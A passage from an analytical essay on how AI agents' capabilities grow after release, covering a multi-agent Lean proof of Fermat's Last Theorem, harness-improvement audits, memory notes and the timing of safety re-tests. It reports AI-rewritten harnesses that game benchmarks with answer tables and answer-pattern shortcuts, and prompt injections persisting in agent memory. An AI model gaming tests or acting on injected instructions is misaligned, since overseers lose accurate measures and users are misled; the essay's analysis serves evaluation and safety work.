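A shared record is much safer to build on when a reliable program checks every entry. Anthropic used such a record to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, but not in a form that a computer could check. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the new proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, over 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

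One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave the agents light direction. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

The first attempts failed. The agents made early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together well. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had built. According to the paper *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents that edit the same files get in one another's way because a change to one theorem can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it, and because agents can't easily divide up interdependent work.

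Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent facing a hard theorem can split it into smaller statements and show that the hard one follows from them. The platform records these links in a graph, where other agents can find the statements that still need a proof. Agents can also search plain-language descriptions of earlier results and use a theorem without reading its proof. In the Fermat project, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

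Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so an agent can't pass on a wrong proof the way Vaid's agents passed on a cheat. But Lean doesn't check that a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. In Prove2Me, people therefore check the main goal, its definitions and a few milestones. An odd intermediate statement does little damage, because it still has to help prove a goal that people have checked.

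Organisation clearly mattered, since the agents got nowhere until they had a good way to divide and record the work. It is less clear how much of that organisation a better model needs. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model repeated the work. They had no Prove2Me and no researcher steering them, only general tools, including a shared code repository and a database where they claimed tasks and left notes. One agent led the other 999, and they finished in 28.7 hours.

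That is about nine times as fast as the first team, because the second team wrote a third as much text (about 2 billion tokens instead of 6 billion) and wrote it about three times as fast. It had at least ten times as many agents, so writing speed increased by a much smaller factor than the number of agents did.

The newer model doesn't account for all of the saving in text. The second team received a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, and part of its speed came from this earlier work. A fair test would give the old and new models the same materials and the same number of agents.

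Few other projects divide up so neatly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to treat one another as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Proving a theorem is an unusually clear request. The bank's agents would have to agree on matters such as whether a customer deserves an exception, which no program can check.

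### How long companies take to reorganise

A company also has to change how its people work before it gets the full benefit of its agents. Someone must decide which cases an agent may handle alone, give it access to the right data and change the jobs of the people who used to do the work. MIT Sloan ME's *Enterprise AI Scales Fast, but Structural Change Lags, Study Finds* summarises a 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 3,200 business and IT leaders. The survey found that the share of employees with approved AI tools rose from under 40% to about 60% in a year, but most companies had not restructured jobs around AI.

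Deloitte also reports that only 31% of organisations expect to have rebuilt at least half of their processes around agents within two years, and 74% within four. Linear interpolation between those figures gives a median of just under three years. If Anthropic kept releasing an Opus model about every two months, it would release about 18 in that time. Deloitte's figures are expectations, not results, and the firm earns money by advising on such projects.

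Smaller changes take less time. In May 2026, Salesforce surveyed 2,025 people who make decisions about AI agents, according to Collab365's *Careful AI agent setup beats racing to launch, survey finds*. Among those whose organisations already ran agents in production, meaningful returns had taken about eight months on average, a period that spans about four Opus releases. Salesforce sells agents, and the average leaves out projects that never reached production, so the typical wait is probably longer.

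The argument from timing assumes that whatever accumulates around a model changes faster than the model does. This is often untrue of a company's procedures, because a new model arrives before the company has finished adapting to the old one. But slow reorganisation delays only the gains that depend on people changing their work. The notes of an agent already in use can still grow every day while the company adapts.

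Two studies suggest why gains take so long to spread through organisations. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) measured the share of tasks in job postings that generative AI could do or assist with. That share fell over time. Companies hiring for different jobs accounted for 52% of the fall, and changes to the tasks within jobs accounted for 39.5%, a proportion that has been growing. *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026), a study of people who work out what new software should do, found that roles and workflows adapt more slowly than the use of AI spreads. Individuals mostly closed the gap by quietly adjusting their own work, so their colleagues have little to copy.

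*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces the productivity gains from AI investment to lasting, firm-specific knowledge that workers acquire on the job. A rival can quickly adopt the same model, but it would have to build much of this knowledge itself.

Companies may reorganise faster for AI than they did for earlier technologies. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) compares AI with electric power, which brought its larger gains only after factories rearranged their floors around small motors. That took decades, partly because owners had to rebuild plants and replace expensive machinery. A company can try a new digital workflow cheaply. Users of OpenAI's Codex have already begun to turn repeated work into skills and plugins.

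An experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups suggests that firms can also learn this from one another. All of them received access to leading models, credits to pay for their use and technical training, according to D^3, a Harvard research institute. The programme lasted three months, Nielsen writes in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Kim, Kim and Koning report in *Mapping AI into Production* that this group found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. Start-ups have few old procedures to replace, but a bank that found the same uses would still have to change the work of thousands of people.

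## Which gains last and carry over to new tasks

A company that reorganises its work around an agent needs to know whether the agent's improvements will last. An agent's score can rise because its harness exploits a quirk of the test or makes more attempts at each task. In one set of experiments, these two causes accounted for about two-thirds of the measured gain. The rest can shrink when a better model arrives or when the facts in the agent's notes change. Anyone comparing an agent's gain with its developer's progress should therefore discount the agent's gain first.

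### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, worked out where the gains come from when an AI rewrites an agent's harness, as in *Self-Harness* and *HarnessX*. They compare four versions of an agent on the practice tasks used to improve the harness, all with the same model. $S_{\text{old}}$ is the score with the original harness and $S_{\text{new}}$ the score with the new one. $S_{\text{more}}$ is the score with the original harness when it gets as much computation as the new one uses, and $S_{\text{clean}}$ is the score with the new harness without the shortcuts that exploit the test. The three parts of the gain are then

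$$T = S_{\text{more}} - S_{\text{old}}, \qquad O = S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{clean}}, \qquad G = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{more}}$$

$T$ is the part of the gain that comes from extra computation. $O$ is the part that comes from *overfitting*, which means exploiting patterns specific to the test. $G$ is the rest of the gain.

If the new harness calls the model ten times as often as the old one, the old harness might get ten attempts at each task and give the most common answer. An AI agent searches the new harness for shortcuts, such as a built-in table of answers, and disables them without changing anything else. A person checks both steps.

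In one case, Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on real software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 13 more of the 48 practice tasks with its new harness than with the old one. The new harness called the model 1.44 times as often, so Ding and colleagues gave the old harness three attempts at each task instead of two, and it solved 3 more. The new harness also warned the model whenever a repair added 12 or more lines, because the successful repairs in the practice set were short. Without rules of this kind, the new harness solved 3 fewer tasks. The remaining 7 of the 13 tasks, or 54% of the gain, came from more general improvements, such as telling the model when an edit had failed to change any file.

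Ding and colleagues tried three methods of improving harnesses with 11 models, in 25 combinations of method, model and test. In 21 of these combinations, the gain was too large to attribute to chance. The table shows the average shares of the gain over those 21, first for each test and then overall.

| Tasks | Combinations | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
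| Multiple-choice research maths (LiveMath) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| Finding varied associations (CREATE) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

The most extreme overfitting happened on the household tasks, which are simulated in text. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and the code grew from 66 lines to 503. The new code listed where 47 kinds of object are usually found and included fixed recipes, such as putting something in the fridge to cool it. It completed all 50 practice tasks without ever calling the small model.

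That program also completed 93.3% of games it had not practised on. These games came from the same simulator and followed the same rules, so testing on new tasks, the usual safeguard against overfitting, would not have revealed the problem. The largest gain in *HarnessX*, 44 points, was also on simulated household tasks, so some of it may reflect the same problem.

The maths questions had a different flaw. In 21 of the 35 practice questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and the option making this claim was always the right answer. All three methods produced harnesses that favoured it. The same option appeared in 53 of the 124 test questions and was again always right. With its new harness, the smallest model answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71.

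Extra computation makes a system more capable, and it may help just as much on new tasks. But the owner could have paid for it on the day the model came out, so its effect belongs in the developer's release tests. Counting it as learning would overstate how fast the agent improves after release. On CREATE, one new harness called the model 20 times for each question. With another model, the old harness did better than the new one when given equal computation.

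The large remainder for software repair is the best sign of real improvement in these results, but it is only an upper limit on that improvement because some shortcuts may have escaped detection. In two of the five combinations, the whole gain counted as remainder, yet the new harness did worse than the old one on new repairs. Both gains were small, at 4 and 6 practice tasks. Choosing the harness by its score on a separate set of tasks didn't reliably prevent such failures. It improved results on new tasks in 10 of 16 cases and worsened them in 6.

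Whether a gain counts as overfitting also depends on what the owner needs. In the banking experiment of Tablan and colleagues, the notes had to include exact card names and amounts, so an audit like this one might well classify many of the notes as shortcuts. They would still be useful to a bank that sees the same disputes every week, but they would be weak evidence that the agent could handle a kind of problem its developer had never tested.

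### More frequent success and new abilities

A gain that survives this audit may mean that the agent succeeds more often at tasks it could already do occasionally, or that it solves tasks it could not solve before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Elicitation or Expansion?* by letting agents attempt each task many times.

*Pass@1* is the average chance of solving a task in one attempt. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others scores 50% on both. An agent with a 10% chance on every task has a pass@1 of only 10%, but its pass@20 is about 88%. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

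$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. With one success in four attempts, pass@1 is 1/4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 1/2. The score for a test is the average over its tasks.

Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 improve the harnesses of several other models. They compared the 20-billion-weight and 120-billion-weight versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on LawBench, where the agent predicts the criminal charges in a legal case.

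| System | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, original harness | 18.86% | 53% |
| Smaller model, improved harness | 44.00% | 56% |
| Larger model, original harness | 27.95% | 60% |

With one attempt, the smaller model with the improved harness led the larger model by 16.05 points. The larger model overtook it at 11 attempts and was 4 points ahead by 64. The improved harness had mostly made the smaller model's existing abilities more reliable. Of the 53 cases it could solve with the original harness, it still solved 49, and these accounted for 84% of the gain in pass@1. It also solved 7 new cases, but the net gain of 3 disappeared when Kim and colleagues prepared the agent's memory once instead of rebuilding it for every round of attempts. Pass@64 was then 53%, the same as with the original harness, while pass@1 was still 43.53%.

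Allowing many attempts can also reward guessing. Kim and colleagues included a test of medical diagnosis with 22 possible answers, and 64 random guesses would include the right one about 95% of the time. Both harnesses scored about 95% at 64 attempts, so that score is almost no evidence of their abilities. LawBench is less vulnerable to guessing because the agent has to produce a set of charges instead of picking one label from a list.

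On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, improved harnesses let an 8-billion-weight Qwen model beat a 32-billion-weight one in single attempts across all questions. But on the hard questions, the smaller model's coverage after 128 attempts was between 70.7% and 73.2% with the improved harnesses, compared with 70.7% with its original harness and 78.0% for the larger model. Kim and colleagues then improved the harness again, using a practice set with more hard questions. This raised the smaller model's pass@1 on hard questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. The percentages fit a set of 41 hard questions, which would make the final gap in coverage two questions.

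Harnesses extended coverage in some cases. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, where an agent works with several simulated apps, coverage rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. The same model matched the best of these results with its original harness and a higher reasoning setting.

A better harness can let a model answer new questions by finding information the model could already use. One HotpotQA question depended on an article about George Litto, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched twice, but its second search only restated the question, and it never found the article in 128 attempts. The improved harness used a name from the first search in its second one. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

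This distinction affects how much warning a developer gets. If the developer lets a model attempt each task many times before release, rare successes can reveal what a better harness may later make routine. On LawBench, repeated attempts would have revealed 49 of the 56 cases that the improved harness solved. Repeated attempts with the original harness would never have revealed the ability to answer the Litto question, because the agent couldn't find the information it needed.

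Kim and colleagues also tested the improved text-classification harness on three new datasets, changing the examples but not the code. After 64 attempts, its coverage was 6 to 11 points below that of the original harness on all three. One dataset consists of questions from bank customers, each with exactly one correct label. The harness chose its instructions based on the number and length of the possible labels, and it picked instructions that allowed several labels, as a legal case may require. When a customer living in the United States asked for a new card, the agent gave one label for ordering a card and another for country support. Only the country support label was correct, so the answer counted as wrong.

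### Notes and training

In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) compare an agent's store of notes to a diary, because notes leave the model's weights unchanged. A diary helps only when its owner consults it and finds the right page. Without the store, the agent has the abilities it started with. It may reason well about the notes it reads, but it can use each lesson only while the harness supplies it.

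Xu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent needs far more examples to master new combinations from notes than from training. Suppose the bank recognises $k$ special circumstances, such as a joint account or a lost card, and has a rule for what to do when any two occur together. The number of pairs is $k(k-1)/2$. The agent's notes cover $n$ of them, and it handles those perfectly. On the pairs without notes, the model reads notes about other pairs and gets at most a share $a$ right. Its overall accuracy is then at most

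$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)a, \qquad N = \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

To reach a target accuracy $q$, the agent therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{q-a}{1-a} \times \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With 10 circumstances there are 45 pairs. If the agent gets 40% of unfamiliar pairs right and the bank wants 90% accuracy, the agent needs notes on at least 38 pairs. With 20 circumstances it needs notes on 159, and with 40 it needs 650. Each doubling of the circumstances roughly quadruples the number of notes.

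A system that learns the underlying rule can avoid this growth, because the number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the rule is. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the rule multiplies two numbers, adds a secret constant and takes the remainder after dividing by a prime number. If the prime is 7 and the pair 2 and 4 gives 4, the constant must be 3, since 8 + 3 = 11 leaves a remainder of 4. Once the constant is known, the rule gives the answer for every other pair, so one example is enough.

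The result depends on the assumption that the model with its notes can't do better than $a$ on unfamiliar pairs. If $a$ is 85% in the example with 10 circumstances, the agent needs only 15 notes. If $a$ reaches the target, the theorem places no lower limit on the number of notes. This can happen when the model works out the rule from a few examples or when a note states the rule. A current agent that can run code could probably find the constant in the arithmetic example as easily as a trained system. Xu and colleagues accept this and recommend measuring $a$ for each use.

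Training also loses its advantage if the rule has no pattern. When each pair has its own arbitrary answer, a model can't infer that answer from other pairs, so a trained model would also need to see nearly every pair. The banking cases of Tablan and colleagues may have been close to this extreme, since notes from other cases hardly helped the agent with a case it hadn't seen before. The theorem matters most for rules with a pattern that the model can't work out from its notes.

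Even then, the theorem assumes a learner suited to the rule, and ordinary language model training may not be such a learner. Xu and colleagues didn't test the claim on a leading model with equal computation for both methods. In the earlier comparisons they cite, training worked better in some cases and notes in others.

In *ENGRAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison using Qwen3-8B on six tests, including household tasks, online shopping and questions about finance. One version kept its original weights and could search a store of past experience. Another was trained on that experience and had no store. The trained version did better on all six tests, by 0.9 to 3.9 percentage points. A system that combined training with selective use of the store did best, beating the untrained version by 3.1 to 8.4 points. Training made modestly better use of the same experience,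 but the store remained useful.

### What a new model does to old gains

Notes and harness code can outlive the model they were written for. To find out how much of a gain survives an upgrade, the owner can test the old and new models with both the plain harness $H_0$ and the improved harness $H_1$. If $S(M,H)$ is the score of model $M$ with harness $H$, the share that survives is

$$\rho = \frac{S(M_{\text{new}}, H_1) - S(M_{\text{new}}, H_0)}{S(M_{\text{old}}, H_1) - S(M_{\text{old}}, H_0)}$$

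*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects SWE-bench Verified leaderboard results from which $\rho$ can be calculated. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the OpenHands harness scored 13.60 points more than the minimal mini-SWE-agent. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the advantage was 5.47 points, so $\rho$ is about 0.40. For another harness, SWE-agent, the advantage fell from 9.60 to 4.07 points, so $\rho$ is about 0.42.

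Part of the fall is unavoidable, because a better model leaves fewer failures for a harness to prevent. But that doesn't explain all of it, because OpenHands also offset a smaller share of the failures that occurred with the minimal harness, 29% for the older model and 16% for the newer one.

Hu and colleagues also ran their own tests with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, comparing the minimal harness with OpenCode, a full product, on 300 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. Among the Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage narrowed from 6.00 points with the weakest to 2.67 with the strongest, a difference of ten tasks that could be due to chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more and made almost no difference to the strongest. This may be because weak models can't use a complicated harness and strong models don't need one for this kind of work.

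The pattern changed when agents had to write a whole program from scratch. On a sample of these tasks, only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode. The table shows OpenCode's advantage over the minimal harness, in percentage points, for the strongest model in each family.

| Model | Software repair | Whole programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.67 | 8.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 | 7.34 |

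Repairs usually follow a fixed routine and change only a few files. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained recent models on this kind of task, which would make the harness less necessary. This fits the hypothesis that post-training has taught models to do what the harness used to do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, reports the same trend for planning and tool use. Writing a whole program takes much longer and leaves more choices open, so a capable model can benefit from better tools and from specialised agents that check its work.

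Researchers disagree about how much harnesses matter. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is nearly twice the 4.9-point range among six leading models in the standard harness.

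In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated many of the runs without changing anything, a control that most such comparisons lack. On 45 hard repairs, an identical rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes from success to failure or the reverse. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

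Liu and Han found harness effects that depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of repairs, probably in part because it did not let the model continue an answer that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks with each harness. Running Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier changed its results by no more than one task. A test with 45 tasks can miss a moderate improvement, but this small change agrees with the flat results that Ben Sghaier and colleagues found over 35 releases of Qwen Code.

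The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to leading models of similar ability, so switching models would change the results little. Liu and Han tested three harnesses, all finished products, with models ranging from a small Qwen model, which solved 10 or 11 hard tasks in Claude Code, to Opus 5.5, which solved 36 or 37. Moving from a basic harness to a good one can bring a large one-time gain, but switching between good harnesses after that seems to add much less on routine repairs.

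How well a harness's gains survive a model upgrade probably depends on what the harness supplies. An instruction to check its work may become redundant or even harmful if the next model is trained to do that anyway. But developers can't train a general model on a refund rule that exists only inside one bank. In the banking experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 gained more from its notes than the weaker Mistral Large did. Local facts may therefore keep their value through several upgrades, as long as they stay true.

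### When memory decays

Notes can lose their value even if the model never changes. Experiments usually repeat the same tasks under the same rules, so they show little about how useful notes remain over months in a real business. Direct measurements of this decay seem to be rare, but a simple calculation shows why it matters.

Suppose a tenth of the bank's policies change each quarter. A note that relies on one policy then has a 66% chance of still being correct after a year ($0.9^4$), while one that relies on three separate policies has a 28% chance ($0.9^{12}$). If the bank doesn't remove outdated notes, they can lead the agent to wrong answers. If an outdated note does as much harm as a correct one does good, a collection of single-policy notes stops helping once half of them are wrong, after about 20 months.

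Adding notes increases the number of correct ones only up to a point. If the agent adds 200 useful notes each quarter and a tenth of its correct notes go out of date in that time, the number of correct notes levels off at about 2,000, much as the number of tricks did in the example of the apes. The owner could raise that level by checking notes whenever a policy changes.

An agent can also lose information within a single long task. When the conversation becomes too long for the model to read, many harnesses shorten or summarise the history. Hu and colleagues tested this on the tasks that required writing a whole program. Shortening the history cut the text sent to the two strongest models by 54% and 77%, but lowered their scores by 4.86 and 3.85 points. Hu and colleagues think the summaries dropped requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later.

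Owners may choose to delete notes once a model has been trained on them. Yang and colleagues tested when this is safe, using a model trained on 600 stored records for HotpotQA. They scored answers by how closely their words matched the correct ones. The trained model scored 71.1 with all the records and 66.8 with only 13. In a more careful version, they removed the records for a skill only if the trained model did well enough on that skill without them. This removed 331 records and left the score at 70.9. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 67.6, which shows that training on a lesson doesn't guarantee that the model has learned it.

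Bad notes can last as well as good ones. Text on a web page or in an email can contain hidden instructions that make an agent misbehave, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. An agent without memory is normally affected only for that session, but one that saves the instructions may follow them again weeks later. Xu and colleagues estimate the risk with a simple model. If each contact with outside text has a chance $p$ of leaving a harmful note, the chance of at least one after $m$ contacts is

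$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

If each contact with harmful text has a one in 10,000 chance of leaving a harmful note, the chance of at least one such note reaches 63% after 10,000 contacts. This calculation assumes that nobody detects or deletes harmful notes, so checks on what the agent saves would lower the figure. A person can read and delete external notes, but if the harmful text enters the training data instead, removing its influence from the weights may be much harder.

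## Putting the two speeds on one scale and choosing when to re-test

A developer that ships corrections every two months has time to respond if an agent's gains take many months, but will be too late to affect them if most come within days. A simple model shows how much difference this makes and gives a way to decide how often to repeat a safety test. Current rules mostly set the timing by calendar or tie it to the release of a new model.

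### How much of the gain arrives first

The model is an illustration with round numbers and doesn't describe any particular company. A developer closes a batch of corrections every $T$ days, and each batch takes $L$ days to train, test and ship. A new behaviour therefore waits between $L$ and $T + L$ days for its correction and, by the same reasoning as for the release interval, the average wait is

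$$W = \frac{T}{2} + L$$

This favours the developer, because it assumes that someone notices and diagnoses the behaviour at once and that every user switches to the corrected model on the day it ships. Anyone with estimates of how long those steps take can add them to $L$.

Suppose the agent learns quickly at first and then levels off. The share of its total gain that it has made after $W$ days is

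$$1 - e^{-W/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that sets how fast the agent learns. It makes 63% of its gain in the first $\tau$ days and 95% in the first $3\tau$. The table shows the share that arrives before an average correction, for an agent that learns in days and one that learns in months.

| Corrections | Average wait | Gain made first, τ = 10 days | Gain made first, τ = 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
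| Every 60 days, with 30 days' preparation | 60 days | 99.8% | 28% |
| Every 5 hours, with 5 hours' preparation | 7.5 hours | 3% | 0.2% |
| The bank's invented delay of 149 days | 149 days | over 99.9% | 56% |
| Never | no end | 100% | 100% |

The 60-day cycle is about the time between Opus models. The five-hour cycle is Cursor's, if we optimistically assume that its engineers always know immediately what to change. The last row applies to a private copy of an open-weight model that nobody updates.

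With the 60-day cycle, the wait is 90 days for a behaviour that appears at the worst moment, and the slower agent has made 39% of its gain by then. If the behaviour appears at the best moment, the wait is 30 days and the agent has made 15% of its gain.

Releasing more often barely reduces how much the fast learner gains before the developer acts. If the developer ships every 30 days instead of every 60, the average wait falls to 45 days, and the agent still makes 98.9% of its gain in that time. To act before the agent has made half its gain, the developer needs an average wait below $0.69\tau$, which is about a week for the fast learner and about four months for the slow one. Few developers can retrain, test and ship a model within a week of a behaviour first appearing, so most would have to use something quicker, such as a new instruction or a return to older weights.

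All of this therefore depends on $\tau$, which nobody has measured well. Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment for SaferAI, tried to extend the estimates of Davidson and colleagues into a trend over time. They concluded that there was too little data to forecast how quickly such improvements accumulate on a fixed model, and that experiments were needed.

The banking experiment of Tablan and colleagues gives a rough value of $\tau$, though in rounds instead of days. When given corrections, the agent running on Mistral Large gained 14 cases over the whole run, 9 of them between the first and second rounds. That is 64% of the gain, so $\tau$ was about one round if 23 cases was the agent's ceiling. At a bank that meets the same problems every week, one round is 7 days, and practically the whole gain would arrive within a 60-day wait. If the problems come back once a quarter, about 48% of it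 would. Four uneven rounds are too few to establish the ceiling, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Sharing notes can make $\tau$ much shorter. In the example of the bank's 200 agents, 45% of the copies would meet the card dispute within a 60-day wait if they kept separate notes. With a shared store, there is a 46% chance that at least one copy meets it within 7.5 hours. Even a developer as fast as Cursor would then often act only after the lesson had spread.

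### Gains that keep growing

Human culture did not level off like this. When there is no ceiling, there is no total gain to take a share of, so the model needs another measure. Suppose the number of things an agent can do doubles every $d$ days, as it might if each skill made the next one easier to find. The share of its present skills that it acquired in the last $W$ days is then

$$1 - 2^{-W/d}$$

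If the number doubles every 60 days, then after a 60-day wait, half of what the agent can do is new since the wait began. After the bank's delay of 149 days, 82% is new, and after the 7.5-hour wait, 0.4% is.

These shares stay constant, but the number of skills that no correction has yet covered grows with the total. An agent with 10 skills has 5 uncovered, and when it has 1,000 skills it has 500. A developer that always takes 60 days to respond therefore has more to check each time. If an agent's growth levels off, the developer has less to check over time, because the agent eventually stops gaining new skills.

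Delay also affects the two differently. After two months without a correction, the fast learner's abilities hardly change in a third, while an agent whose skills double every 60 days will have 41% more of them after another month.

Experiments so far show little sign of this kind of growth. One of the self-editing harnesses in *HarnessX* got worse in later rounds, and 35 releases of Qwen Code brought no clear improvement in bug repair. But most experiments are short, and an agent that improves slowly looks much the same at first whether or not its improvement will level off. With $\tau$ at 180 days, an agent makes 5.4% of its eventual gain in the first ten days and 5.1% in the next ten, so a tester would need months of data to see the improvement slow.

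### Comparing the gain with a new model

Even if an agent makes 99.8% of its gain before a correction, the gain may be very small. A natural way to judge its size is to compare it with the progress a new model brings, since developers already treat a new model as a reason to repeat their tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score rises by about 2.3 points in 60 days and 5.7 points in 149 days.

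An agent's success rate on one test isn't on this scale, but a common statistical model can translate it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the model for a related index of mathematical ability. It gives the chance $p$ that a system answers a question correctly by

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a(\theta - b)$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ shows how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If an agent's notes raise its success rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$, they have the same effect on that question as an increase in ability of

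$$\Delta\theta = \frac{1}{a}\left(\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

Suppose one model succeeds on 30% of the cases in a banking test, and a model 10 index points stronger succeeds on 50%. The log odds rise by 0.85 over 10 points, so $a$ is about 0.085 per point. If notes raise an agent's success rate on the same test from 25% to 40%, the log odds rise by 0.69, which is equivalent to about 8 index points, or seven months of progress in the best models.

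The 8-point gain applies only to banking cases. If the banking test were one of 40 equally weighted tests and the notes helped with none of the others, the average would rise by 0.2 points, or about five days of progress. Whether the notes are a large or trivial gain depends on which tasks matter to the reader.

The banking experiment shows the same contrast with real scores. In the fourth round, Mistral Large with notes from corrections solved 23 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 without notes solved 24. On these cases, adding notes helped almost as much as switching to a much stronger model. But the notes hardly helped Mistral with cases it hadn't seen before, whereas a stronger model usually does better on those too.

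For safety testing, the developer should measure gains on tests of each dangerous ability, such as moving money without approval, because a gain in one ability barely changes an average over many subjects. When the gain on one of these tests is as large as the gain a new model usually brings on it, the developer has the same reason to re-test as after a release.

### Rates that look faster than they are

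Rates measured over short intervals come out too high here, as they did for Perreault's pots and arrowheads. An agent that will gain 20 percentage points in total, with $\tau$ at 10 days, gains about 10 points in its first week. Extrapolating from that week gives a rate of 525 points a year, but the agent gains only 20 points in the whole year. The safest interval to use for both the agent and the developer is the response delay, because we want to know how much changes before a correction arrives.

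Frequent releases can exaggerate the developer's progress in a different way. Suppose the best model a company could release improves by a steady 14 points a year. If the company releases once a year, the best model its customers can use is on average half a year behind, or 7 points. If it releases every 60 days, the average gap is about 1 point. When the company switches from the first schedule to the second, the best available score rises by about 6 extra points, although the research is no faster than before.

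Epoch AI dealt with this by drawing a straight line between successive record scores instead of holding the record flat until the next release. Progress on the index had still sped up, as had progress on two other measures, one of mathematics and one of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was roughly two to three times as steep as for earlier models.

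All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, though it also has less data from before reasoning models. A bank therefore can't assume that models improve at customer service as fast as the index rises.

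### A margin for improvement after the test

A developer can allow for later gains by leaving a safety margin between what the system can do on test day and the level that would require stronger protections. If the margin is $M$ points and the agent's total gain will be $G$, the gain uses up the margin after

$$R = -\tau \ln\left(1 - \frac{M}{G}\right)$$

days. With a total gain of 20 points and a margin of 8, the developer has about 5 days before it must re-test the fast learner and about 92 days for the slow one. A margin of 15 points would extend this to about 14 and 250 days. If the margin is larger than the total gain, this agent's learning never makes a re-test necessary.

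A fixed re-testing schedule doesn't work for an agent that keeps gaining skills. Suppose the margin covers 5 new skills and the number of skills doubles every 60 days. An agent that starts with 10 skills uses up the margin in 35 days, but an agent with 40 skills uses it up in 10 days. The developer would do better to run a short test often and start a full one when the agent has used, say, half of the margin. That leaves time to finish the full test before the agent uses up the rest.

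METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried in 2024 to find out how large such a margin should be. Its proposed testing procedure included a margin for gains that the developer, or outsiders, especially those with stolen weights, might make before the next round of tests. METR measured possible gains on 195 moderately easy agent tasks, such as repairing a server, cloning a simple game and answering questions that required web research.

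METR first kept the harness simple and changed the model. The original GPT-4, before post-training, succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. The 25-point gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best harness.

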